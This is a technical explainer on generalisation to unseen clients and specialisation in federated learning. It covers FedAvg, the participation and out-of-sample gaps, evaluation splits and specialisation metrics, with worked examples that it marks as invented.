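# Generalisation and specialisation in federated learning: performance on unseen clients and on similar clients

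## Global models, client models and how clients differ

In federated learning, many holders of data, called clients, train a machine learning model together without pooling their data. Clients can be phones, hospitals, banks or laboratories. A server sends a model to the clients, which train it on their own data and send back the changed model. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) list later uses in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, including next-word prediction on Android, personalised speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and joint projects among hospitals and among banks.

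Clients' data differ, often greatly. Millions of people may use a keyboard model trained on far fewer phones, and a model that thirty hospitals trained together may work far better for a few of them than for the rest. This raises the questions of whether a model trained this way generalises, meaning that it works for clients that took no part in the training, and whether some version of it can specialise, meaning that it works especially well for one client or a group of clients with similar data.

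### One round of FedAvg

A model here is a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures the model's errors on examples with known answers. The standard way to train a model on data spread across clients is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). It runs in rounds of four steps.

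1. The server picks some of the clients and sends each of them the current weights, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains its copy on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch of them, works out which change in the weights would lower the loss on that batch, moves the weights a little that way, and goes on to the next batch. It may go through its data once or several times.
3. Each client returns its changed weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The examples stay where they are.
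4. The server averages the returned weights, counting clients with more data more heavily. The average is the new global model.

With $S_t$ for the set of clients chosen in round $t$, the averaging step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\; w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and return the values 2.4, 1.8 and 2.1 for one model parameter. The server weights each value by the client's share of the examples, which gives 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 2.04, and does the same for every other parameter. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general rule that allows any relative weight for each client. Equal weights would give 2.1 here, and the client with 100 examples would count as much as the one with 600.

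Averaging two neural networks sometimes fails to produce a useful one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognising networks on 600 images each and averaged them. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg gives all clients in a round the same starting point, which is why the averaging step tends to work.

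The same paper has a larger test, on next-word prediction. The team grouped 10 million public social-media posts by author, making each of more than 500,000 authors a client, and used 200 clients per round. After 35 rounds, the model picked the right next word out of 10,000 candidates 10.5% of the time. A simpler method, in which clients took a single training step per round, needed 820 rounds to reach the same accuracy. At most 7,000 authors can have contributed in 35 rounds, and the test posts came from authors outside the training set, so the score measures accuracy on unseen clients, meaning clients whose data played no part in training. The participation gap is the difference between accuracy on participating clients and accuracy on unseen ones, so measuring it also requires a score for participating clients on fresh data of their own.

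### Models for everyone, for one client and for a group

FedAvg produces a global model, one set of weights that every client shares. The copies that clients train along the way are temporary. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that on phones these copies never make the predictions the user sees.

A client model, often called a personalised model, is adapted to one client's data, and that client keeps and uses it. The simplest way to get one is fine-tuning, in which the client trains the finished global model a little further on its own examples. This suits phones well because each training round can still involve only a few hundred of them, and the server sends the model to all the others just once, when it is ready.

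A group of clients with similar data can also train and share a cluster model, which falls between a global model and a client model. The groups may be based on an observable attribute, such as region or device type, or an algorithm may infer them from how the clients' models behave.

All of these need a baseline, and the natural one is local training, where each client trains on its own data without sharing anything. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) include it in *Motley*, a benchmark for client models, for that reason, and note that it can be competitive when clients have enough data. A client model that beats the global model may still do worse than local training.

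Ye, Fang and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that when clients' data differ, their copies of the model can diverge, and the shared model can end up worse than models trained locally. But a client may also have too little data to train a good model alone. In the experiments of *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* (2025), groupings that left clients alone or nearly alone did poorly, while clients benefited from sharing with others whose data came from the same or a similar source. Whether a client benefits from federation depends on how much data it has and how unusual that data is.

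### Phones and organisations

Researchers usually separate two settings, and the word "unseen" means something different in each.

In cross-device federated learning the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them in any one round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and 100,000 to 10 million devices that ever help to train a given model. For example, 1,000 phones a round for 2,000 rounds makes two million places, so in a population of 100 million phones at least 98 million never help to train the model. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, therefore treat clients as random draws from a large population, many or most of which may never take part. Because most clients in this setting are unseen, a model that worked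 only for participating clients would be close to useless.

The phones that train the model are not quite a random sample. A phone typically joins only while it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi, which mostly means at night, so at any given hour the server receives many more updates from some time zones than from others. Training can also need more memory than running the finished model, in which case some phones will use a model they could never have helped to train. In these ways, unseen clients differ systematically from participating ones.

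Google recently moved the training of models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, from phones to servers. In the new system, described by Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted data that only secure server hardware running publicly listed programs can decrypt, and the training happens on that hardware. Google's researchers now define federated learning by the client's control over its data rather than by where the computing takes place. The older system let a phone contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours, and had to wait for phones to become available. The new one reaches more devices and can schedule their data evenly. That should weaken the night-time bias, but owners can still opt out, and phones that upload nothing remain unseen clients.

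In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations, typically between two and a hundred. All of them usually train in every round, and the organisations that train the model are generally the ones that use it. The usual question is therefore how well the model performs on new data from a known client, such as next month's patients at the same hospital. Unseen clients are organisations that join later. *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (2026) argues that new clients with distinct data may arrive after training and need a model of their own, and its experiments simulate this by keeping 20% of clients out of training.

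Some clients seem likely to join late in practice, because these federations form slowly. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on such projects and found that adoption is still limited, more by contracts, trust and incentives than by algorithms.

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes four US supercomputers that jointly fine-tuned a language model, each with data for a different kind of chemistry task, such as reactions at one site and property prediction at another. The global model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and the model consistently beat those that each site had trained alone. But the test covered all the tasks, and a model that has seen only reactions is likely to do badly on the others. The result shows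 that the global model combined the sites' knowledge, but not whether it was better at reactions than the model trained only on reactions.

### How clients' data differ

These differences are called heterogeneity. The distribution $P_i(x, y)$ describes how often each pair of input $x$ (such as a photo or the words typed so far) and label $y$ (the correct answer) occurs at client $i$. It can be factored as $P_i(x \mid y)\,P_i(y)$ or as $P_i(y \mid x)\,P_i(x)$, and Avent and colleagues classify heterogeneity by which factor varies between clients.

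The mix of labels, $P_i(y)$, can differ. Their example is kangaroos, which appear in photos from Australia and from zoos and almost nowhere else.

Inputs can differ between clients, so that $P_i(x)$ or $P_i(x \mid y)$ varies. For example, people write the same digit with different slants and stroke widths, and snow covers parked cars in winter only in some places.

Clients can also differ in $P_i(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an input, so the same input can have different correct answers on different clients. For example, two people may type the same opening words but want different next words, or one may label a sentence friendly that the other labels rude.

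Finally, clients can hold very different amounts of data. McMahan and colleagues built a dataset from Shakespeare's plays in which each of the 1,146 speaking roles was a client. Many roles had only a few lines, while a small number had a great many.

Real datasets probably mix all of these, and Ye and colleagues add differences in quality, such as one client's labels containing more mistakes than another's. These differences need different remedies. If only the look of the inputs varies and the right answer for a given input is the same everywhere, one global model can in principle be right for everybody, provided it sees enough variety. But when clients have the same inputs and different right answers, no shared model can fit them all well at once, as Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *pFL-Bench*. If half the clients want answer A to some input and half want B, any model that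 gives everyone the same answer is wrong for at least half of them, however much data it trains on.

Avent and colleagues describe a way around this by including facts about the user in the input, such as words they often type or the app they have open. Two users then no longer give the model the same $x$, so a single global model can answer them differently. Few public datasets contain such information, which makes the idea hard to study.

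Most experiments with artificial splits vary the label mix, because it is easy to divide an ordinary image collection by label. McMahan and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, giving most of 100 clients only two digits each. FedAvg then needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, against 20 when they shuffled the images first. With the Shakespeare roles the effect was reversed, and training reached the target accuracy in 41 rounds on the real roles but took 192 on a shuffled, evened-out version. They guessed that a few roles with a lot of text made local training especially productive. More heterogeneity therefore does not always make training slower, and a result from an artificial label split may not carry over to clients that differ naturally.

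### Why one global model may fail on both counts

FedAvg aims to minimise the average loss over the participating clients, weighted by the amount of data each holds. This average excludes unseen clients, so the global model works for them to the extent that they resemble the clients that trained it. It can perform poorly on them because too few clients took part or because those that did were unrepresentative. More training won't necessarily help, since a model can overfit to its participating clients much as it can to its training examples.

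The average also does not give any single client the model it would choose for itself. Wang and colleagues warn that a global model may be so far from one person's usage that it is useless to them. Avent and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each client's examples all have the same label, but the label differs between clients. A good global model may be very hard to find in this case, while a perfect client model is trivial because it always gives the same answer. That client model is useless to any client with a different label.

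Ordinary experiments show milder versions of that trade-off. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of human activity recognition, the global model scored 0.81 on a global test set, 0.08 below a model trained on pooled data. The client models scored above 0.8 on their own clients' data but only 0.55 to 0.7 on the global test. The 0.81 and the scores above 0.8 come from different tests, so comparing them does not show that the client models outperformed the global model on local data. The client models did clearly worse on the global test, where both kinds of model faced the same examples. *FedKPer* (2026), which studies medical images, starts from the same problem. Differences between clients' data hurt the global model's local performance and generalisation, and client models recover local performance at the expense of generalisation.

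A drop in performance on other clients' data may not matter to a hospital that only treats its own patients, but it matters a good deal to whoever has to provide a model for a new client. If the new client has labelled examples, it can fine-tune the global model or choose the cluster model that fits them best. However, according to *Towards Instance-wise Personalized Federated Learning via Semi-Implicit Bayesian Prompt Tuning* (2025), which proposes its own method, most existing methods for making client models struggle with clients that weren't in the training, especially when their data are very different. A new phone with no examples cannot fine-tune yet. It can still use a cluster model if clients are grouped by region or type of device, but if they are grouped by their data, it has to start with the global model.

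## How the two properties are defined and tested

When a model does badly on a new client, a single test score doesn't show whether it has overfitted to its training examples or to the clients that supplied them. Yuan and colleagues give definitions that separate these two kinds of overfitting.

### The out-of-sample gap and the participation gap

The definitions start from a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ over the population of clients. Each client $c$ has its own distribution $P_c$ over examples $z = (x, y)$. Sampling an example means drawing a client $c$ from $\mathcal{Q}$, then drawing $z$ from $P_c$.

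Write $f(w; z)$ for the loss of a model with weights $w$ on example $z$, $S$ for the set of participating clients, and $z_{c,1}, \dots, z_{c,n_c}$ for the training examples of client $c$. Yuan and colleagues define three average losses, which they call risks:

$$F_{\text{train}}(w) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{c \in S} \rho_c \, \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} f(w; z_{c,i})$$

$$F_{\text{val}}(w) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{c \in S} \rho_c \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_c}\big[f(w; z)\big]$$

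$$F_{\text{unseen}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{Q}}\Big[\rho_c \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_c}\big[f(w; z)\big]\Big]$$

$F_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the training examples. $F_{\text{val}}$ is the expected loss on fresh data from the same clients. $F_{\text{unseen}}$ is the average loss over the whole client population. In a large population, the participating clients are a negligible part, so this is in effect the loss on unseen clients. The weight for each client is $\rho_c$.

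The two gaps are differences between these losses:

$$\text{out-of-sample gap} = F_{\text{val}}(w) - F_{\text{train}}(w)$$

$$\text{participation gap} = F_{\text{unseen}}(w) - F_{\text{val}}(w)$$

A positive gap means that the model does worse on the less familiar data. For accuracy, where higher is better, the subtraction is reversed, so a model with 86% accuracy on participating clients' fresh data and 85% on unseen clients has a participation gap of one point. The sign convention varies between papers. Chen and colleagues subtract the participating clients' accuracy from the unseen clients' accuracy, so a gap of −2.00 in their results means that accuracy is two points lower on unseen clients.

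The participation gap exists only because clients differ. If all clients had the same distribution and the same weight, $F_{\text{val}}$ and $F_{\text{unseen}}$ would be the same number for any model. The converse is false: clients can differ a great deal without producing a gap. With equal weights, let $p(z)$ be the probability density of examples in the whole population and $p_S(z)$ the average density over the participating clients. Then

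$$F_{\text{unseen}}(w) - F_{\text{val}}(w) = \int f(w; z)\,\big(p(z) - p_S(z)\big)\,dz .$$

The gap is small when the participating clients together resemble the population, even if each one is unusual. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is why they saw almost no gap with label splits. A client in a label split may hold only a few labels, but its images of those labels are drawn from across the dataset, so a modest number of clients together represent all of it.

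Whether the weights $\rho_c$ count clients equally or in proportion to their data can reverse a ranking of methods. Chen and colleagues report both averages for classifying sentences as positive or negative, with 50 clients. One of their methods fine-tunes a global model trained with FedProx, a variant of FedAvg. Weighted by data size, it scored 79.9% against 74.9% for FedAvg. With clients counted equally, it scored 58.7% against 76.3%. The method evidently worked well for the large clients but poorly for many of the small ones.

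### The three-way split

Nobody can average over all possible clients, so experiments estimate the three losses from a dataset already divided among clients. Yuan and colleagues hold out some clients entirely, for example 20%, then hold out a share of each remaining client's examples, perhaps also 20%, and train on the rest. With 100 clients of 100 examples each, this gives the following blocks.

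| Block | Examples | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of participating clients | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | $F_{\text{train}}$ |
| Held-out data of participating clients | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | $F_{\text{val}}$ |
| All data of unseen clients | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | $F_{\text{unseen}}$ |

Earlier experiments typically held out either whole clients or part of every client's data, but not both. Holding out only whole clients gives $F_{\text{train}}$ and $F_{\text{unseen}}$, whose difference is the sum of both gaps. Holding out only part of every client's data gives $F_{\text{train}}$ and $F_{\text{val}}$, but no information about unseen clients.

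In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, on handwritten letters and digits, the global model scored 91.8% on training data, 86.3% on fresh data from participating clients and 85.4% on unseen clients. An experiment that held out clients but no data from participating clients would have shown only the total drop of 6.4 points, and a reader might have attributed all of it to the new writers, who account for 0.9 points.

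Wu and colleagues split the data differently for phones and for organisations. In their tests for phones, they divide the clients into training, validation and test groups. They use the validation clients to choose settings such as the learning rate, and keep the test clients for the final score. In their tests for organisations, they divide each organisation's examples instead, and every organisation takes part in training. Each split suits its setting, but neither measures a participation gap, and the scores for organisations do not show how well the model would perform for a hospital that joins later.

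The three-way split holds out clients at random from those that could have joined training. Phones that are rarely or never able to join probably differ more from the participating ones than these held-out clients do, so the measured gap is likely to be too small.

The number of held-out clients also matters. Three of the twelve datasets in Chen and colleagues' benchmark have only five clients each, so holding out 20% leaves one unseen client. The gap is then the difference between that client and the other four, and its size may depend more on which client was held out than on the training method.

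Yuan and colleagues suggest that a federation could quote its participation gap to potential members as the benefit of joining. This works if members and non-members are otherwise alike. If they differ in other ways, part of the gap reflects those differences, and a newcomer shouldn't expect to gain that part by joining.

### What papers call generalisation

"Generalisation" can refer to a score on unseen clients, a pooled score, or a score on a wholly new domain. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

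Yuan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean performance on unseen clients. In *FedAvg for HAR*, "generalization accuracy" is the score of each client model on the combined test data of 15 people, all of whom took part in training. This pooled score is useful for judging what would happen if a client's data came to resemble the other participants', but it doesn't show whether the federation would work for someone new.

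Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025) compute the same kind of score in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and call it out-of-distribution generalisation. The name fits a client model, since most of the pooled data come from other clients' distributions, but not the global model, which trained on all of those distributions.

When data is split among clients by label, a locally trained model's score on the pooled data can show little beyond the fact that it never saw some of the classes. In one of Hussaini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, each client held two classes. Locally trained models scored 85.71% on their own clients' data and 16.98% on the pooled data. A model that recognised its own two classes 85.71% of the time and got everything else wrong would score almost the same on the pooled data, 0.2 × 85.71 = 17.1%.

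Pooled tests also differ in the data they use. Some use the participants' test data as they are, so the mix of labels follows the clients. Others, such as *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption*, use a separate test set on the server in which every class counts equally. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also uses a test set that covers all classes. It reports an "unseen" accuracy, but "unseen" refers to classes missing from a client's training data, and all the clients belong to the federation. *Closing the Alignment-Maturity Gap in Federated Prototype Learning* (2026) uses a test set with every class but scores each client only on the classes in its own training data. The result is closer to an own-data score than to a pooled one, even though all clients share the test set.

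A wholly new domain is a harder case, such as when a model trains on clients' photographs and is then tested on line drawings. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with their own setting, in which clients are drawn from one population. In their setting, the training data come to resemble that population as more clients join, so the participation gap should shrink. In a standard out-of-distribution test, the new data by definition never contribute to training, and adding more clients of the old kind may not help at all.

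A new hospital may resemble those already in the federation, or it may be the first with a different make of scanner. Ten hospitals hardly make up a population, so whether to count an eleventh as a draw from the same population is a matter of judgement.

### What an unseen client may use before the test

Scores on unseen clients also depend on what those clients are given. In the strictest test, they receive only a finished model and use it as it is. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) tests held-out clients this way, using images from 100 classes, with ten classes per client. One competing method, pFedPG, which makes models for individual clients, scored very well on participating clients but poorly on held-out ones. The paper cautions against judging pFedPG by this result, because the method wasn't designed for such a test.

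Chen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with Ditto, a method that trains a client model alongside the global one. In a handwriting task, Ditto reached 88.39% on participating clients but 2.20% on unseen clients, which is about what guessing among 62 characters would give. Ditto does not specify which model an unseen client should get, and Chen and colleagues tested it unchanged, although giving unseen clients the global model was an obvious alternative. Scores this low reflect a gap in the method's specification and are weak evidence about the quality of its models.

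Other tests let the newcomer use its unlabelled data. This is realistic for photos, since a new phone may hold many unlabelled ones. Keyboard data is different because the next word the user types is itself the label. *On-Demand Unlabeled Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) proposes one network that condenses the newcomer's unlabelled data into a short description and another that turns the description into the weights of a model for that client. The method in *UPFL* (2023) keeps a shared model and adds a small network that estimates how badly the shared model is doing on each example, using only that model's outputs. The newcomer adjusts the shared model to lower this estimate, then uses the adjusted model to label the same data.

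Some comparisons are between methods that use different information. In *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning*, the proposed method builds a model for each held-out client from a descriptor of that client, while the competing methods cut a model of the right size out of the global model without using any information about the client. Some of the proposed method's advantage may therefore come from the extra information in the descriptor.

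The most generous tests give the new client labelled data. Wu and colleagues divide each test client's examples into two equal halves, one for adapting a model and one for scoring it. In their handwriting dataset the average client has 198 examples, so each half has about 99. When the examples are dated, as in their collection of posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, they use the older half for adapting and the newer half for scoring. Otherwise they split at random, which makes the two halves more alike than past and future data would be, and they note that this can favour fine-tuning.

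A model fine-tuned on 99 of a client's labelled examples will often beat a global model that has used none of them, but the difference reflects the value of the labels as well as the method. A model trained locally on the same 99 examples is a fairer comparison.

The participation gap can also be measured after adaptation. Yuan and colleagues suggest counting the clients that helped train the starting model as participating, letting all clients fine-tune, and then comparing the scores of participating and non-participating clients. A method could have a large gap before fine-tuning and almost none after it, which would help new clients that have labelled data but not those without it.

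### Measures of specialisation

The usual measure is the own-data score, the accuracy of a client model on held-out data from its own client, averaged over clients. It is easy to compute but depends heavily on how hard each client's data are to classify. A client with two classes has an easier task than one with ten, since random guessing between two classes is right half the time.

Lin and colleagues drew each client's label mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to split labels. A smaller value of its parameter $\alpha$ makes the mixes more uneven, so fewer classes dominate each client. When they lowered $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.1, the score of a method called FedLog on clients' own data rose from 76.80% to 88.90%, while its score on a test with all classes fell from 29.32% to 19.50%.

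Own-data scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same dataset. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2026), a review of methods in which clients learn from one another's predictions, concludes that scores are not directly comparable across studies, which divide their data in many different ways and use from 2 to 179 clients.

Scores also depend on when a client is tested. Hussaini and colleagues test each client just after it receives the new global model and again after it trains further on its own data. In the two-class CIFAR-10 test, FedAvg's own-data score was 31.05% before this further training and 87.96% after it. Strictly, only the later score belongs to a client model, but papers that report a FedAvg score don't always specify which one it is.

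A client model's gain over the global model is more informative than its score on its own client's data alone, provided that both models are tested on the same examples. *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* (2026) reports the accuracy of shared models on a global test and that of client models on their own clients' data, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the gain. *FedAvg for HAR* avoids this by scoring four kinds of model (local training, training on pooled data, the global model and client models) on every client's own data and on the combined data. Jamoussi, Serra and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning*, also score both the global model and the client models on both kinds of data, and describe the choice between the models as a trade-off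 between "global generalization" and "local specialization".

The gain over local training is a separate measure, which shows whether the client needed the federation at all.

An average can also hide clients that got worse. Wu and colleagues therefore report the share of clients whose accuracy fell after fine-tuning, which was 14% on the Stack Overflow data although the average rose. This share is noisy when clients have little test data. With 20 test examples, one answer changes accuracy by five percentage points, so some clients will appear to gain or lose by chance.

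Testing whether a model specialises to a group requires scoring it on other clients with similar data. Neither of the grids above contains such a score, because they cover only a client's own data and all clients' data together. The test also requires deciding which clients are similar. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* counts clients as similar if the same artificial process generated their data. In its experiments, the processes differ only in which labels occur and how often, so similar clients are those with a similar mix of labels.

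Outside such simulations, researchers have to infer similarity, often from how well a model does on a client's data. This can be circular, because a client assigned to the cluster model that best fits its examples will do well on those same examples. Wu and colleagues avoid this by letting clients choose a cluster model using the adaptation half of their data and scoring the choice on the other half.

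### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a global model together, and each then makes its own client model. A and B have similar patients, while C's are quite different. D is an unseen hospital that joins afterwards and does not adapt any model. Each hospital has the same number of test examples. The accuracies below are invented.

| Model | On A | On B | On C | On D (unseen) |
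|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| A's model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B's model | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| C's model | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The global model averages (0.80 + 0.78 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.76 on the participating hospitals and scores 0.68 on D, so its participation gap is 0.08. One hospital is far too few to estimate the gap for a population. The gap also depends on how the average is weighted. If C had four times as many test examples as each of A and B, and the average were weighted by the number of test examples, the 0.76 would become 0.73 and the gap 0.05. The out-of-sample gap is not in the table because computing it requires accuracy on the training data.

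The client models have a mean own-data score of (0.90 + 0.88 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.90, against 0.76 for the global model on the same data. On the pooled data, the global model scores higher. It still scores 0.76, while A's model averages 0.75 over the three hospitals, B's 0.74 and C's 0.63, for a mean of 0.71.

Even 0.71 overstates how well the client models perform on other hospitals, because a third of each pooled score comes from the hospital the model was made for. Without that hospital, the average is 0.61. This effect would be tiny with 100 clients, but many experiments have only about ten.

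The client models again score higher than the global model on similar hospitals. A's model scores 0.84 on B and B's model scores 0.83 on A, an average of 0.835, while the global model averages 0.79 on the same two hospitals. A's model is better for B than the global model is, and nearly as good as B's own. On C, A's and B's models would do much worse than the global model, scoring 0.50 and 0.52 against its 0.70.

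| Measure | Global model | Client models | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean own-data score | 0.76 | 0.90 | Client models |
| Pooled score | 0.76 | 0.71 | Global model |
| Score between the similar hospitals A and B | 0.79 | 0.835 | Client models |
| Score on unseen D | 0.68 | 0.57 (average of the three) | Global model |

D should start from the global model whether or not it has labelled data, because the best client model reaches only 0.60 on D's patients. The table doesn't show how well D would do after fine-tuning.

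Comparing the client models with local training could change the assessment again. Suppose A would have reached 0.86 by training alone and C would have reached 0.93. A's client model is 0.10 better than the global model and 0.04 better than local training, so A gained from the federation. C's client model has the largest gain over the global model, 0.22, but is 0.01 worse than the model C would have trained alone.

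### Sums, differences and minimums

Since the measures disagree, several researchers have combined them into one number. Hussaini and colleagues add the own-data score to the pooled score:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \mathrm{Acc}(L) + \mathrm{Acc}(G)$$

$\mathrm{Acc}(L)$ is the mean own-data score and $\mathrm{Acc}(G)$ is the mean pooled score of the same models. In the invented example, $\mathrm{Acc}(L) + \mathrm{Acc}(G)$ is 0.90 + 0.71 = 1.61 for the client models and 0.76 + 0.76 = 1.52 for the global model, so the client models have the higher sum.

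Very different models can have nearly the same sum. In the two-class CIFAR-10 test, scored just after the server's update, local training got 85.71 + 16.98 = 102.69. Hussaini and colleagues' method, which blends each client's previous model with the new global one, got 71.68 + 31.91 = 103.59. A hospital that treats only its own patients would clearly prefer the model with 85.71. Someone who needs a model that copes with all ten classes would reject both, but would find the one with 31.91 less bad. Adding the scores gives a point on each the same weight, and there is no particular reason why that should suit either user.

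They also count the clients whose score on their own data exceeds a chosen threshold. This count is a useful addition to an average, which a few clients with very high scores can raise.

*One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* takes a difference instead, which it calls the learning gap:

$$\mathrm{LG} = \big|\, f(h, D_i) - f(h, D_o) \,\big|$$

Here $h$ is the model, $D_i$ the held-out data of client $i$, $D_o$ the label-balanced test set on the server, and $f$ the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's predictions for a label that are correct with the share of that label's examples that it finds. This gap is unrelated to the participation gap, despite its name, because both its parts concern models for participating clients.

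A small learning gap means that the model does about equally well, or equally badly, on both tests. A model that scores 0.30 on both has a gap of zero, as does one that scores 0.90 on both. With the invented pooled score standing in for the balanced test, the global model has a gap of 0 and the client models one of 0.19, so the global model does better on the difference, whereas the client models did better on the sum. Because the gap is an absolute value, it also doesn't show which score was higher. The paper reports both scores as well, and its criterion for a useful client model is that it raises the score on clients' own data without an excessive loss on the balanced test, which the learning gap alone cannot establish.

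Lin and colleagues score each client by the lowest of three accuracies: on its own data, on classes missing from its training data, and on its two rarest classes. They average these scores over the worst quarter of clients and call the result the personalisation floor. High accuracy on one test can't make up for low accuracy on another, as it could if the three were added. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.1$, the BTFL method had the highest own-data accuracy, 89.45%, but a floor of 0.84%. Lin and colleagues' own method had an own-data accuracy of 73.81% and a floor of 63.85%.

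Whether the second profile is better depends on whether clients will ever encounter the classes they lack. If a clinic will never see a certain disease, a floor that includes it penalises the model for a harmless weakness, but if the clinic's patients may change, the floor is a useful warning. The floor, the sum and the learning gap all describe models for participating clients, so a method could do well on all three without having been tested on an unseen client.

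## What theory says about new clients and about similar clients

For a very simple kind of model, a short calculation shows exactly how large a gap of each kind to expect, and when a client should prefer a shared model to one of its own. The published theorems cover many more kinds of model, but most of them have the same structure as this calculation and are less precise.

### Estimating a mean

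Suppose $K$ hospitals each want to estimate the average blood pressure of their own patients. Hospital $k$'s true average is $\theta_k$, and it has $n$ measurements, each equal to $\theta_k$ plus random noise with variance $s$. The true averages are drawn at random from a population with mean $\mu$ and variance $t$, so $t$ measures the heterogeneity between clients. In this example a model is a single number, and its error for a client is the expected squared distance from that client's true average.

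A hospital that trains locally averages its own $n$ measurements, and its error is $s/n$.

The global model is the average of all $Kn$ measurements. Part of its error is noise, with variance $s/(Kn)$. The rest is mismatch, because the average $\bar\theta$ of the $K$ true values differs from any one hospital's value. For a participating hospital, $\bar\theta$ contains $\theta_k$ itself with weight $1/K$, so

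$$\bar\theta - \theta_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \neq k} (\theta_j - \mu) \;-\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)(\theta_k - \mu).$$

The terms are independent and their variances add up to

$$\frac{K-1}{K^2}\,t + \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2 t = t\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big).$$

For an unseen hospital, $\bar\theta$ does not include the hospital's own value, so the mismatch has variance $t/K + t$. The table gives the three errors and their values for $s = 1$, $t = 0.1$ and $K = 10$.

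| Model | Tested on | Error | $n = 5$ | $n = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | Its own client | $s/n$ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Global model | Participating client | $s/(Kn) + t(1 - 1/K)$ | 0.11 | 0.095 |
| Global model | Unseen client | $s/(Kn) + t(1 + 1/K)$ | 0.13 | 0.115 |

The participation gap is $2t/K$, which is 0.02 in both columns. It shrinks as more clients take part and doesn't depend on how much data each one has. Local training beats the global model for participating clients once $n$ exceeds $s/t$, which is 10 measurements here. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of clients, because the factor $1 - 1/K$ cancels when the two errors are set equal.

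Adding clients always lowers the global model's error on an unseen client, but never below $t = 0.1$, the error of the population mean itself. With five measurements per client, the error falls from 0.13 with ten clients to about 0.10 with a thousand. Adding data per client helps less, since ten clients with unlimited data would still leave an error of 0.11. For participating clients with 20 measurements each, adding more clients makes the global model slightly worse, because each client's own data then count for less in the average.

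A client model can do better than either baseline by blending them. If a client gives weight $\lambda$ to its own average and $1 - \lambda$ to the global one, the best weight is $\lambda = t/(t + s/n)$, and the error becomes

$$\frac{s}{Kn} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\frac{(s/n)\,t}{s/n + t}.$$

With five measurements, the blend has an error of 0.08, against 0.11 for the better baseline. With 20, its error is 0.035, against 0.05. The advantage is greatest near the threshold. At $n = 10$, both baselines have an error of 0.10 and the blend has 0.055. No blend of this kind can have less than half the error of the better baseline.

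These are averages over clients, and an individual client's error may be quite different. The global model's error for hospital $k$ is $s/(Kn)$ plus the squared distance between $\theta_k$ and $\bar\theta$. With five measurements each, a hospital does better alone if $\theta_k$ is more than 0.42 from $\bar\theta$. If the true averages follow a normal distribution, this applies to about 16% of hospitals, even though federation nearly halves the average error.

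*Model-sharing Games* (2020) derives exact errors of this kind for linear regression, which includes estimating a mean as a special case. It allows clients to have different amounts of noise and each client to choose its own weight for every other client's estimate. Local training and the single global model each correspond to a particular choice of weights.

### Two groups of similar clients

Now suppose the ten hospitals, with five measurements each, form two clusters of five. The total variance is still 0.1, but 0.08 of it lies between clusters and 0.02 between hospitals in the same cluster. A cluster model averages 25 measurements instead of 50, so its noise is 0.04 rather than 0.02, but it avoids most of the mismatch.

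| Model | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | Its own client | 0.200 |
| Global model | Participating client | 0.078 |
| Cluster model | Participating client of that cluster | 0.056 |
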